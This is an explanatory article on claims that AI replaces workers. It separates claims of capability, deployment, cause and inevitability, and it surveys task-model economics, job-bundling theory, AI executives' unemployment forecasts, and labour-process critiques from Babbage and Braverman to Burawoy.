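# Does AI replace workers? Critiques of automation claims, from labour-process theory to AI-blamed layoffs

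## What the sentence "AI replaces workers" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people usually associate with intelligence, such as answering questions, recognising images or writing computer code. Much of the current argument about work concerns large language models, which learn from large collections of text and can write, summarise, program and operate other software. Many economists, engineers and executives expect them to take over a large share of the paid work people now do. Critics in labour history, sociology and media studies reply that talk of replacement often conceals human work, exaggerates what the machines do and suits managers and investors.

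When people on either side say "AI replaces workers", they may mean that a program can answer a customer's question, that a company has handed its phone lines to the program, that somebody lost a job as a result, or that nobody could have prevented it. Much of the disagreement comes from shifting between these meanings.

### Automation, tasks, jobs and the labour process

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system performing on its own a function that a human formerly carried out. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a survey of the economics, similarly defines it as equipment, robots, software or algorithms taking over tasks that labour previously performed. Both definitions concern functions or tasks, and neither mentions job loss.

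A task is a unit of work within a job, such as correcting a bill or booking an engineer's visit. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, maintains standard definitions of the larger units so that countries can compare their statistics. The *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar. One agent's post on a phone company's billing desk is a job, and it belongs to the occupation of customer service work.

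Much new technology doesn't automate any work. In an example from Acemoglu and Restrepo's chapter, a better drill makes workers more productive at drilling, but they still do the drilling. Other technologies create new tasks. Automation also comes in degrees, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) emphasised in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and it changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. On a support desk, for example, software might draft a reply for an agent to approve, or send it without an agent's involvement.

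In the sociology of work, the labour process is the activity in which workers turn materials or information into a product, including who decides how they do it and at what pace. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, listed its elements as the work itself, the thing worked on and the instruments. For a support agent, these are the conversation, the customer's problem, and the phone, database and script. Chris Smith's *Rediscovery of the Labour Process* explains that sociologists care who decides because employer and worker normally agree a wage in advance but leave the work itself open. The employer has bought a person's time and still has to get work out of it. A program that prompts agents with what to say next can change that bargain even if every agent keeps the job.

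### One announcement, four claims

Suppose a fictional phone company publishes this notice: "We are closing 500 customer support positions. AI now does this work. Like everyone in our industry, we had no alternative."

A company that says AI has replaced its workers is making four claims. The first is capability, that the system can do the work. The second is deployment, that the company is using the system for that work. The third is cause, that the company cut the positions for that reason. The fourth is inevitability, that nobody could have chosen otherwise. Any one of these claims can be true while the other three are false.

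| The only true claim | What happened at the company |
|---|---|
| Capability | The software could have answered customers as well as the agents did, but the company never installed it. Managers closed the positions after losing a large contract, and they could have moved the agents to other work. |
| Deployment | The software now takes every call and handles most of them badly. Managers had settled on the cuts beforehand, to save money after a merger, and could have kept the agents. |
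| Cause | Directors closed the positions because they expected software to take over the calls. It failed its trial and never went into service. They could have waited for the trial to finish. |
| Inevitability | The company was running out of cash and would have shut down without the cuts. No software could do the agents' work, and none did. |

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), an economics paper that models such decisions, similarly distinguishes exposure (an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up), adoption, the reassignment of tasks and a change in employment. Evidence about one stage does not show whether the next has happened, so each of the company's four claims needs its own test.

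### Capability

The phrase "this work" is vague. Yong Suk Lee (2026), in *Position*, describes capability in terms of which tasks a system can perform at a given level of quality and cost. If software answers simple billing questions correctly but invents refund rules for complicated ones, whether it can do the support agents' work depends on how many invented rules the company will tolerate.

Exposure scores are a poor guide here. In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues object that the usual scores measure whether automating a task is feasible and ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. A high score for customer service would be weak evidence even that AI could do the work at this company, because the people who produced the score never saw its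 products, records or customers.

It is tempting to reply that AI does tasks, not jobs, and that jobs are therefore safe. There is something to this. del Rio-Chanona and Ernst's review compares production to a checklist on an assembly line: welding the chassis is no substitute for fitting the brakes, and a car without either is unfinished. If software does nearly everything on an agent's list, somebody still has to do the rest. But the company can regroup the leftovers. Suppose the software takes over four-fifths of each agent's working time, the number of enquiries stays the same, and any agent can pick up any remaining task. The remaining fifth of 500 jobs then amounts to 100 full-time jobs. Four hundred positions can go, although the software cannot do a single agent's job from start to finish. (The company would still have overstated its case by 100 positions.)

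A fair test would give the software an unselected stream of the company's own enquiries, including angry callers and garbled accounts, while human agents handled a similar stream. Reviewers would grade both sets of answers without knowing which were the software's. They would also count repeat calls and staff corrections, since the cost of fixing poor answers may offset the savings from using the software.

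### Deployment

A company can own a capable AI system and hardly use it. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, arrange the evidence in four nested layers: what AI can do, what usable products offer, what workers use, and what workers delegate. They count a task as delegated when someone has built AI into the way it gets done. A file that gives an AI system its goal, procedure and tools records a decision to delegate, while a log of a worker typing a question into a chatbot may record only a passing experiment.

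The three researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for such files and matched them to the official task lists of occupations. These files are better evidence of deployment than a chat log, but most of the people who publish them are technically sophisticated early adopters. A file also shows only what its author intended to delegate, not whether the system did the task well or whether anyone's job changed.

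For the phone company, the useful evidence would be what share of enquiries the software closes with no human involvement, when that began, and where the other enquiries went. When 500 people leave, each of their tasks passes to the software, the remaining staff, an outside contractor or the customers themselves, or is no longer done. The company has mentioned only the software. Evidence that it was paying a call centre abroad to take over some of the work would make it much harder to attribute the job losses to the software alone.

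Banerjee and Singh's model helps to explain why one firm hands tasks over to AI and another, with access to the same system, does not. The AI total combines the cost of developing the system, spread over the number of times the firm uses it, with the costs of running it and of the capability the task requires, plus an allowance for unreliable output, regulatory breaches and reputational damage. The human total combines pay and the cost of skill with an allowance for errors, absence and turnover. Reassigning the task saves the firm money only if the AI total is smaller. A large company with simple enquiries may therefore switch while a small one with legally delicate enquiries does not. The model describes what a cost-minimising firm would do, but real managers may follow fashion or misjudge the risks.

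### Cause

To say that AI caused the cuts is to say that the company would have kept the 500 positions if the software had not existed, and nobody can observe whether that is true. AI could be the cause in two different ways. The software might have taken over the calls and left the agents with too little to do, or the directors might have cut the positions because they expected that to happen. In the second case, people lost their jobs because of AI, or a belief about AI, even if no machine ever did their work.

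At a single company, dates and documents are the best evidence. The first version is doubtful if the board approved the cuts before anyone had tested the software, if customer numbers had fallen enough to make the agents redundant anyway, or if the company had opened a support office in a cheaper country. Rehiring a few months later would suggest that managers had expected too much of the software, which fits the second version well.

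Lee's position paper explains why it is misleading to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Firms deploy AI where they expect the highest returns and meet the fewest obstacles, so adopters differ from other firms even before they adopt it. Causation can also run the other way, for example when a shortage of workers leads a firm to invest in AI.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, addresses the problem that workers whose jobs were already changing might be the ones who took up AI. The researchers grouped workers by broad occupation and country, then compared AI use in each group with the tasks its members reported losing or gaining. They controlled for occupations that change quickly everywhere and for upheavals common to a whole country. Then they replaced each group's actual AI use with a prediction based on the occupation's exposure and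 the general level of AI adoption in the country. The prediction does not depend on the group's own decisions to adopt AI, so changes already under way in its jobs should not affect it.

That holds only if, once the allowances are in place, exposure is linked to changes in tasks through AI use alone. If the countries quickest to adopt AI were also the quickest to send exposed office work abroad, the method would count the effects of offshoring as effects of AI. Even a sound estimate is an average over large groups of workers, so it cannot show why one phone company closed 500 positions.

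### Inevitability

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation is inevitable. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice for software engineers. They infer that technology follows a path nobody chooses, because independent inventors often arrive at the same device at almost the same time and civilisations with no contact developed similar technologies. In their view, societies can give up a technology when a substitute works about as well, as with nuclear power, but not when it offers a unique and overwhelming advantage, as with nuclear weapons. They see such an advantage in full automation, since a fully autonomous system can multiply without the worker that an assistive tool always needs. They therefore conclude that full automation will win, and call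 the choice between automating jobs and assisting workers "a false choice".

*Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's direct reply, rejects this determinism and argues that people can advance some technologies ahead of others. Even if Mechanize is right, its conclusion is only about what humanity will build in the long run. Mechanize's essay allows that AI will assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, and that delay or regulation may be possible. The argument does not show that a phone company had to close 500 positions this year, when it could have retrained the agents or let their numbers fall as people left.

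A more modest argument appeals to competition: if rivals automate, the company must too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a mathematical model of this situation. A firm that automates a task saves the wage *w* minus the cost of the AI, *c*. The displaced worker has less to spend, and that reduces demand. Because each firm keeps its own saving but bears only part of the lost demand, firms automate more than would be best for them jointly. With enough competing firms, the model gives

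α^NE > α^CO

where α is the rate of automation, NE marks the outcome when each firm decides alone and CO marks the outcome they would choose together. Falling wages do not remove the problem. They make automation less attractive by shrinking the saving, but they also depress workers' purchasing power.

In such a market, a director could truthfully say that holding back alone would cost the company money. But it would be false to say that nobody could have chosen otherwise, because a rule binding all the firms would change the outcome. The model rests on assumptions about spending and competition, so it shows that the first statement can be true while the second is false, but not how often this happens. A more direct test of the company's claim that it had "no alternative" would be to look for similar firms, with the same software and similar costs, that kept their agents and stayed in business.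 A few such firms would be enough to refute the claim.

### The replacement view and its critics

The replacement view holds that AI systems can do a growing share of paid tasks more cheaply than people, and that employers will therefore need fewer people for those tasks. The control critique, which comes from Harry Braverman's writing on the labour process, holds that employers use machines to cheapen work and to take decisions about it away from workers. According to the hidden-work critique, many systems sold as automatic depend on people whom customers never see, an arrangement the writer Astra Taylor named "fauxtomation". The story critique treats "AI is replacing workers" as a story that benefits those who tell it and changes what people do whether or not it is true.

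These critiques are independent of one another. If the phone company's software really does handle four-fifths of the work, with no concealed staff, the hidden-work critique is wrong about this company. The control critique may well still be right if the 100 remaining agents read their lines from a screen and a newcomer could learn the job in a week. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) describes how, in general, workers become easier to replace and lose bargaining power once a machine embodies the skill. The reverse could be true of a start-up that has no support staff to discipline but pays contractors to write answers that it sells as the output of AI. A chief executive who blames AI for cuts that falling sales made necessary is giving a false reason, whether or not the company uses AI.

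The critics also dispute different parts of the announcement. Evidence of hidden workers bears on the claims about capability and deployment. Someone who holds the control critique can accept both claims, and may even welcome evidence for them, since software that works makes an employer's threat to replace people more credible. The story critique mostly disputes the claims about cause and inevitability. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, found that industry witnesses frequently presented AI development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded from the same belief that attempts to pause AI were unfeasible. If enough legislators reason this way, predicting that nobody will restrain the technology helps bring that outcome about.

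Any of the critiques can be wrong about a particular firm, and an outsider with the right records could check. Payrolls and supplier contracts would show whether there were concealed workers. If the agents kept their pay and discretion after the software arrived, the control critique would have little to explain. If board papers gave the same reason as the public notice, that would be strong evidence that the company was not using AI as a pretext, though the notice might still persuade its competitors that they had no alternative either.

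## The case that AI does replace workers

Agriculture employed 40% of the American workforce in 1900 and employs under 2% now, according to *The task is not the job*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent. Other industries grew, so the decline did not leave a third of the country permanently out of work. People who expect AI to replace workers on a large scale accept the usual economic explanation of why workers came through this change, but argue that part of that explanation no longer holds.

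### The task model

The usual explanation is the task model, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe it, a firm assigns each production task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. When machines get better or cheaper, firms shift some tasks from workers to machines. Demand for labour then changes in three ways.

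The immediate effect is displacement. If software answers half of a company's customer enquiries and the total number stays the same, the company needs fewer hours from its agents.

The output effect comes next. The firm switched to the machine to save money, so its costs fall. If the firm lowers its prices, customers buy more, and it needs more labour for the tasks that people still do. Customers may also spend the money they save on something else, which creates work in other industries.

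The last change is reinstatement, in which new tasks appear for people. App developers, data scientists and drone pilots do work that earlier technology created.

Employment falls if displacement outweighs the other two effects. Mediocre machines may be worse for workers than excellent ones. Acemoglu and his co-authors warn of "so-so automation", in which the machine is only marginally better than the worker. The firm still gives the task to the machine, but it saves too little to raise demand much.

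### How far lower prices can save jobs

Suppose a product costs $100 to make, of which $60 is labour. AI cuts the labour needed per unit by 30%, which lowers the cost by $18, to $82. Assume for simplicity that the AI is free, wages stay the same and competition forces firms to cut their prices by the full 18%.

What happens to jobs now depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is ε at every price, sales grow by a factor of 0.82^(−ε). Each unit needs 70% of the labour it used to, so employment as a fraction of its old level is

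0.70 × 0.82^(−ε)

| Elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10% | −23% |
| 1 | +22% | −15% |
| 1.8 | +43% | about 0 |
| 2 | +49% | +4% |

The same software therefore adds jobs in one industry and eliminates almost a quarter of the jobs in another. Output must grow by 43% to keep everyone employed, and customers will buy that much more only if the price elasticity of demand is about 1.8.

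The example also shows how so-so automation can reduce employment. If the AI costs $12 per unit to run, the price falls only to $94, and employment drops by about 21% even with an elasticity of 2.

These figures cover a single industry, and what happens in other industries matters just as much. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite work by the economist James Bessen on what households buy as they get richer. Households may not want many more cars or fridges, but they do want more health care, so jobs lost in one industry can reappear in another. This depends on customers having money to spend. In the model of competing firms in *The AI Layoff Trap*, displaced workers cut their spending, which weakens this recovery in jobs.

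The task model does not by itself predict mass unemployment, because its basic versions assume that displaced workers move smoothly into other jobs, at lower pay if necessary. Anyone who forecasts mass unemployment needs a further reason to think that those workers will not find other jobs, or will not find them in time.

### Why the new tasks may not go to people

The most prominent advocate of such a forecast is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his January 2026 essay, which described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". A power loom could only weave cloth, so mill owners still had to hire people to keep the accounts, and the loom could not take over occupations that did not yet exist. If AI can do cognitive work in general, it may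 be able to do the new tasks as well as the old ones. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, by the commentator saanyaojha, summarises the argument as a claim that the jobs that would normally emerge are the kind of cognitive work that AI is also well placed to do.

Amodei also argues that AI is moving up the range of human ability as well as across professions. In coding, for example, models went from mediocre to strong to very strong. If the same happens throughout office work, a displaced paralegal gains little by retraining as a financial analyst, because the two jobs draw on similar abilities.

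AI is also improving quickly. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produces most of the leading AI companies' code. Someone who starts a two-year training course may find that AI can do the new job before the course ends.

The speed of AI progress and the generality of the technology support different conclusions about jobs. If a narrow technology advanced quickly, workers would have a painful few years but could then catch up. A fully general technology that advanced slowly would give people time to prepare, but might permanently reduce the demand for their work. Amodei's warnings of a crisis within five years depend on speed, and his warnings of lasting job loss depend on generality.

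Economists usually answer the claim about generality with comparative advantage. Even if AI did everything better than people, computing power would be limited, so firms would profit most by using AI where its lead was largest and hiring people for the rest. This guarantees people some work but not a decent wage. If a firm could rent any number of AI systems that each did a clerk's whole job for $2 an hour, it would have little reason to pay a clerk more than that. Amodei thinks the pace of the technology may overwhelm both comparative advantage and the output effect.

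Some economists have modelled outcomes this drastic. Anthropic (2026), in its Economic Policy Framework, cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that includes scenarios in which economic output doubles but wages collapse. It places Acemoglu, who expects modest growth, at the other end of the range. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, explains a model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb in which abundant AI "geniuses" displace routine workers, but people move to tasks at the frontier of knowledge.

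The disagreement is largely about whether there will always be some work that only people can do. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, labour's share of income collapses in the models of Korinek and his co-authors only if AI can eventually automate all jobs. If some jobs can't be automated, the share can hold steady even as more jobs become automatable, provided progress is not too fast.

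### What company leaders have forecast

On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported an interview with Amodei. In the reporters' paraphrase, he warned that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, so by May 2030 at the latest. Neither Amodei nor the reporters gave a probability.

Amodei has restated the forecast several times since then, and not always in the same direction:

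- In January 2026 he wrote that if progress continued at its current pace, AI would be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.
- Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* quotes a blunter version that he gave Fox News: "Entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems."
- In May 2026 he sounded more hopeful. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, the other 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, noted that he immediately added a caveat about the speed of AI.
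- In June 2026 he wrote of a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", which might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

The May version restates the output effect as the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. But in the worked example, cutting labour per unit by 90% would lower the cost from $100 to $46. Employment would hold up only if sales rose tenfold, which requires an elasticity of about 3. Such a rise is conceivable for software but hard to imagine for tax returns.

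Unlike the 2025 forecast, the June version gives no figure or deadline, but it adds that the losses may last. Later reports do not clearly revise the forecast. In September 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported three levels of disruption that Anthropic had outlined for the US job market, under a headline that gave a period of four years, but these were possible scenarios rather than predictions. On 25 November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (International Business Times UK, 2026) summarised Amodei's warning as covering "some" entry-level white-collar jobs, a claim that almost any outcome would satisfy.

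Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that for lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. However, a firm could automate most tasks without cutting most jobs. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as a sort of mid-level engineer. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* describes a near-consensus among insiders at the top AI companies that most people will soon lose their jobs to AI, first in offices and later, as robots improve, in manual work. Sam Altman of OpenAI has been more optimistic, arguing that past technologies brought prosperity that earlier workers could not have imagined.

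These people sell the technology whose power they describe. Axios pointed out that Amodei gave his 2025 warning after a day on stage promoting his company's products. That is a reason to want evidence beyond their word, but it does not show that they are wrong or insincere. (Amodei also proposed a tax on AI companies, which he said was not in his economic interest.)

Forecasts also differ within Anthropic. Peter McCrory, its head of economics, wrote in July 2026, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", and added that he meant because of AI. His forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, so both could be right, but only if AI raises unemployment quickly after July 2027.

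### Jobs as bundles of tasks

When the fictional phone company's software took over four-fifths of its agents' work, only 100 jobs remained because any agent could pick up any leftover task. The best theoretical reply to the replacement view is that firms may not be able to regroup work so easily. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that employers hire people for jobs, which are bundles of tasks, and that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to split the bundle.

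In their model, a job has two tasks. AI can help a worker with one task while the worker remains responsible for both, or it can do that task alone while a person does the other. In a weak bundle, the firm can easily separate the tasks. AI takes over one of them, the job narrows, and employment can fall if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, the firm cannot reassign the tasks independently, so AI makes the worker better at the job without replacing them.

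Garicano's essay gives three reasons why a bundle may be strong. One is that firms often cannot tell in advance what a customer will need. A routine call about a bug may uncover a much more delicate problem with the account. Yanhui Wu, one of his co-authors, spent time at a Chinese customer service firm that had used a specialised model for two years and still found its human agents indispensable. A senior manager there said that separating the routine tasks would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", which would cost too much.

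Doing one task can also make a person better at the next. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. When AI drafts a document that a person signs, it may be hard to tell who is at fault for a mistake, so banks, regulators and clients want somebody to hold responsible.

Garicano extends this last point to management. Marketing staff, engineers and lawyers in a company want different things, and someone has to decide who loses. People accept a manager's decisions partly because she can lose her job or be sued if they go badly. Garicano admits that AI could in principle acquire this kind of standing, but the courts, licences and company registers that support it for people took centuries to build.

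Accounting is his clearest example. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million of them and projects 5% growth through 2034, but a 6% fall for bookkeeping and accounting clerks. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, tasks that are easy to separate from other work, while accountants interpret tax law for particular clients and sign audits. The contrast fits the theory, but the growth figures are forecasts, and the Bureau could be underestimating AI.

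His example of travel agents is less comforting than he makes it sound. Travel agent employment is more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak because customers could easily book flights themselves. The agents who stayed moved into elaborate, expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. But the average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left first.

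Radiologists are another common example. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that their average income reached $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015. They spend most of their time on work other than diagnosis, as the bundle theory predicts. But the article also reports that models do worse in hospitals than in tests, and that regulators and insurers resist fully autonomous systems. Better models or looser rules could remove these obstacles, so the example does not show how much protection the bundle alone provides.

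### What a strong bundle does not protect

A strong bundle protects a kind of job, but not necessarily the number of people who do it. Suppose AI lets an accountant serve twice as many clients while every task stays in her job. Her firm then needs half as many accountants unless clients buy more accounting, so the effect on employment again depends on the elasticity of demand.

Gans (2026) raises a related problem in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*. Protecting a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. A law partner who gets her first drafts from AI keeps her job, and may do it better, but she no longer needs the junior associate who used to write them.

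The bundle of tasks in a job can also change. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models what holds a bundle together. It treats a job's wage bill as the total skill its tasks require multiplied by the total time they take. If two tasks each need one unit of skill and one unit of time, one worker who does both costs (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4, because the firm pays for both skills the whole time. Two specialists cost 1 + 1 = 2, plus the cost of handing work from one to the other. The firm therefore keeps the tasks in one job only if a hand-off costs more than 2.

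If AI does one of the two tasks, a person only has to check the result, which takes a fifth of the skill and a fifth of the time. One worker doing both tasks then costs 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, while two workers cost 1.04 plus the hand-off. The firm now keeps the tasks together if a hand-off costs more than 0.4, so AI has made a combined job more attractive. But the combined job takes 1.2 units of time, down from 2, so the firm needs 40% fewer hours of human work unless output rises.

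If AI also makes hand-offs easier, for instance by briefing each worker on what the last one did, jobs may split up after all. In a July 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano called this unbundling the real threat to workers. If coordination becomes easy, he argued, little of each job remains, more people can do it, and pay collapses.

### Where the predictions differ

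Both sides expect AI to hurt junior office workers. Garicano accepts that it is disrupting the early stages of professional careers, and Gans's model shows how this could happen in a firm whose senior jobs are safe. A fall in graduate hiring would therefore not settle the dispute, and other outcomes would be better evidence.

| Question | Replacement view | Bundle reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs shrink most? | Those whose tasks AI does well, at steadily higher levels of ability | Those whose tasks are cheap to separate, even if AI does equally well at tasks in other jobs |
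| What happens as AI improves? | Firms let go the people they had kept to guide and check it | Workers in strong bundles produce more and remain in the job |
| Who does newly created work? | Increasingly AI, soon after the work appears | People, where the work involves trust, authority or unpredictable requests |
| What happens to unemployment? | It could reach 10–20% by 2030 and might stay high | Rich countries that can fund the transition avoid mass unemployment |

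The first row suggests the fairest test. Researchers could compare pairs of occupations in which AI does a similar share of the tasks equally well, but the tasks are easy to separate in one and hard to separate in the other. If both lost jobs at the same rate, that would be strong evidence against the bundle theory. The researchers would have to rate the bundles beforehand, since otherwise anyone could defend the theory by calling every lost job a weak bundle. Nobody can yet do this reliably. The summary of Garicano's talk acknowledges that there is little good research on which bundles will survive, and *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that direct evidence on how AI changes the mix of tasks in real projects is limited.

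Jobs that hardly existed before large language models, such as supervising teams of AI agents, may be the best test of the replacement view. If AI takes over these jobs within a year or two of their appearing, and keeps doing so with each new kind of work, reinstatement is failing as Amodei fears. If employers are still hiring people for these jobs in 2030, he will have been wrong about reinstatement, the part of the task model on which his case most depends.

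## Labour-process theory: machines as a means of managerial control

Bethlehem Steel once asked engineers at General Electric (GE) for help because it could not get the men who ground its steel rolls to produce more. The operators set their own output, perhaps eight rolls a day. GE designed an automatic grinder that let managers set it instead. The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) gives this as one example of a much wider conflict.

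Bethlehem faced the open wage bargain described earlier, because it had paid for hours rather than results. Marx distinguished labour power, the capacity to work that the employer buys, from labour, the work the person then does. Minotakis and Faras, in *Nothing Is Inevitable But Class Struggle*, quote Harry Braverman's remark that the purchase is "infinite in potential" but that its results depend on the worker's state of mind. Labour-process theory holds that employers choose machines partly to close the gap between the capacity they buy and the work they get, and partly to pay less for each hour.

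### Strikes and the price of skill

The idea that machines help managers control workers began with Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired factories. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), he praised the self-acting mule, which automated much of the work of well-paid cotton spinners. Manufacturers had asked the engineer Richard Roberts to develop it during a spinners' strike, and Ure concluded that science in the service of capital would make rebellious workers docile. Marx accepted Ure's observation but condemned what Ure had praised. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, quotes Marx's description of machinery as "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes". Marx added that one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 to serve as weapons against revolt.

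The mule turned out to be a poor example for both of them, and its history suggests that employers may buy a machine to break a union and fail. A 1979 study by the economic historian William Lazonick found that the spinners kept their place at the new machines for decades, along with their union and their authority over their assistants. Employers found it convenient to have the spinners supervise.

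In 1832, Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed some of the first calculating machines, gave a different reason for reorganising work, one that applies even without strikes or machines. A worker who does a whole job must be able to do its hardest part, and the employer pays for that ability all day. Babbage wrote that an employer who divides the job "can purchase exactly that precise quantity" of skill and strength that each part requires.

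Suppose a job takes two hours of skilled work, at $40 an hour, and six hours of simple work, at $15 an hour. If one skilled person does all of it, the labour costs

8 × $40 = $320

If the employer divides it, the labour costs

(2 × $40) + (6 × $15) = $170

The saving is $150, or 47%, although nobody works any faster. A firm with four such jobs a day could replace four skilled workers with one skilled worker and three cheaper ones. Its daily wage bill would fall from $1,280 to $680. It would still employ four people, so a count of jobs would show no change at all, but three of the skilled jobs would have gone. (Supervision and the hand-offs discussed earlier would use up some of the saving.)

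### Braverman on thinking and doing

Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith, named this the Babbage principle in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the book that founded labour-process theory. He argued that Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", had turned the principle into a method for running a whole workplace. As a foreman, Taylor was troubled that his men together knew, by his estimate, ten times as much as he did.

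Taylor's remedy had three parts, according to Pasquinelli's summary of Braverman's account. Managers gather the workers' traditional knowledge and turn it into rules. They separate conception (planning the work) from execution (doing it). They then use the knowledge that only they now have to dictate each step. Taylor wrote in 1903 that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop".

Braverman called the result for workers the degradation of work. Later writers usually call it deskilling. The job needs less skill, so a newcomer can learn it quickly and the person who holds it loses bargaining power. Machines help this process but are not essential to it. A machine can fix the method and speed of a job in advance, which a foreman would otherwise have to enforce by standing over people.

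Braverman thought the same thing was happening in offices. In his account, a mid-nineteenth-century clerk often kept the books, wrote the letters and knew the whole business. By the 1970s, a large company might employ rooms full of people who each handled one kind of form or punched data into cards. He concluded that people could no longer infer much about how skilled a job was from the fact that it was white-collar.

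He relied for evidence about machines on James Bright of Harvard Business School, who was no radical. In *Automation and Management* (1958), Bright reported on thirteen highly automated production systems. He ranked machinery on 17 levels, from the bare hand to equipment that adjusts its own operation. The skill an operator needed rose over the first four levels, as workers moved from hand tools to powered ones. It began to fall once the machine controlled the work, and at the highest levels most kinds of skill fell almost to nothing. Bright found that automation raised skill requirements much less than managers at the time widely assumed.

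Bright's curve is good evidence against the assumption that better machines always need more skilled operators, but it is weaker evidence for Braverman's general claim because it describes only the people who run the machines. If a plant replaces ten machine operators with three less skilled ones and two electronics technicians, the operators' job has lost skill, but the plant's work as a whole may not have.

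### Has work lost skill?

This became the deskilling controversy, and much of the disagreement depends on what researchers count. Suppose our fictional phone company gives its 100 remaining agents a script, which cuts the time needed to learn the job from twelve weeks to one. It also hires 20 programmers, each with four years of training. Average training at the company rises from 12 weeks to more than 35. Every agent's job now requires less skill, but the company could truthfully report that its workforce is more skilled on average than before.

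The sociologist Paul Attewell objected in *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) that case studies of declining crafts cannot establish a trend for the whole economy, since skilled jobs may be growing elsewhere. In *The Clerk Deskilled: A Study in False Nostalgia* (1989), he argued that much nineteenth-century clerical work was already routine, which would mean that office work lost less skill than Braverman supposed.

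The statistics do not clearly support either side. Kunst (2019), in *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers*, argues that researchers missed substantial deskilling in factories since the 1950s because they compared production workers as a group with white-collar staff. When he looked at differences among production workers, he found that automation had reduced the demand for skilled craftsmen.

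But *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, a study of the highly automated US communications industry, found that jobs there became more skilled between 1950 and 1980, and less skilled only afterwards. Braverman published while skills there were still rising. If deskilling were a general law of automation under capitalism, it should have been easiest to see in industries like this one.

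I think employers can use machines to deskill workers, and often have, but automation does not necessarily lead to deskilling. Marx himself may not have consistently believed that it does. In *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, Adler recalls Daniel Bell's observation that Marx's work contains two accounts, one in which deskilling helps to drive the classes apart and another that is more complicated.

### Why workers cooperate

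Braverman said little about how workers respond to managerial control. Donald Roy, a sociologist who took a job in a machine shop in the 1940s, recorded a superintendent demanding 25 or 30 pieces by 11 o'clock. The men laughed, and the superintendent had to grin too. One of the men said, "What he wants and what he is going to get are two different things."

Michael Burawoy went to work in the same shop thirty years later and asked why, given all this, the men worked as hard as they did. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he answered that they were playing a game they called "making out". The company paid by the piece, with a bonus for beating the quota. Some jobs had generous quotas and others nearly impossible ones, and workers took pride in the tricks that let them earn a bonus on both. They also avoided beating a generous quota by too much, in case the company cut the rate. As Qin and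 Cheon explain, Burawoy thought the game produced consent. People absorbed in beating the quota felt they were acting freely, and in one sense they were, but they were also accepting the rules under which the company profited from their effort.

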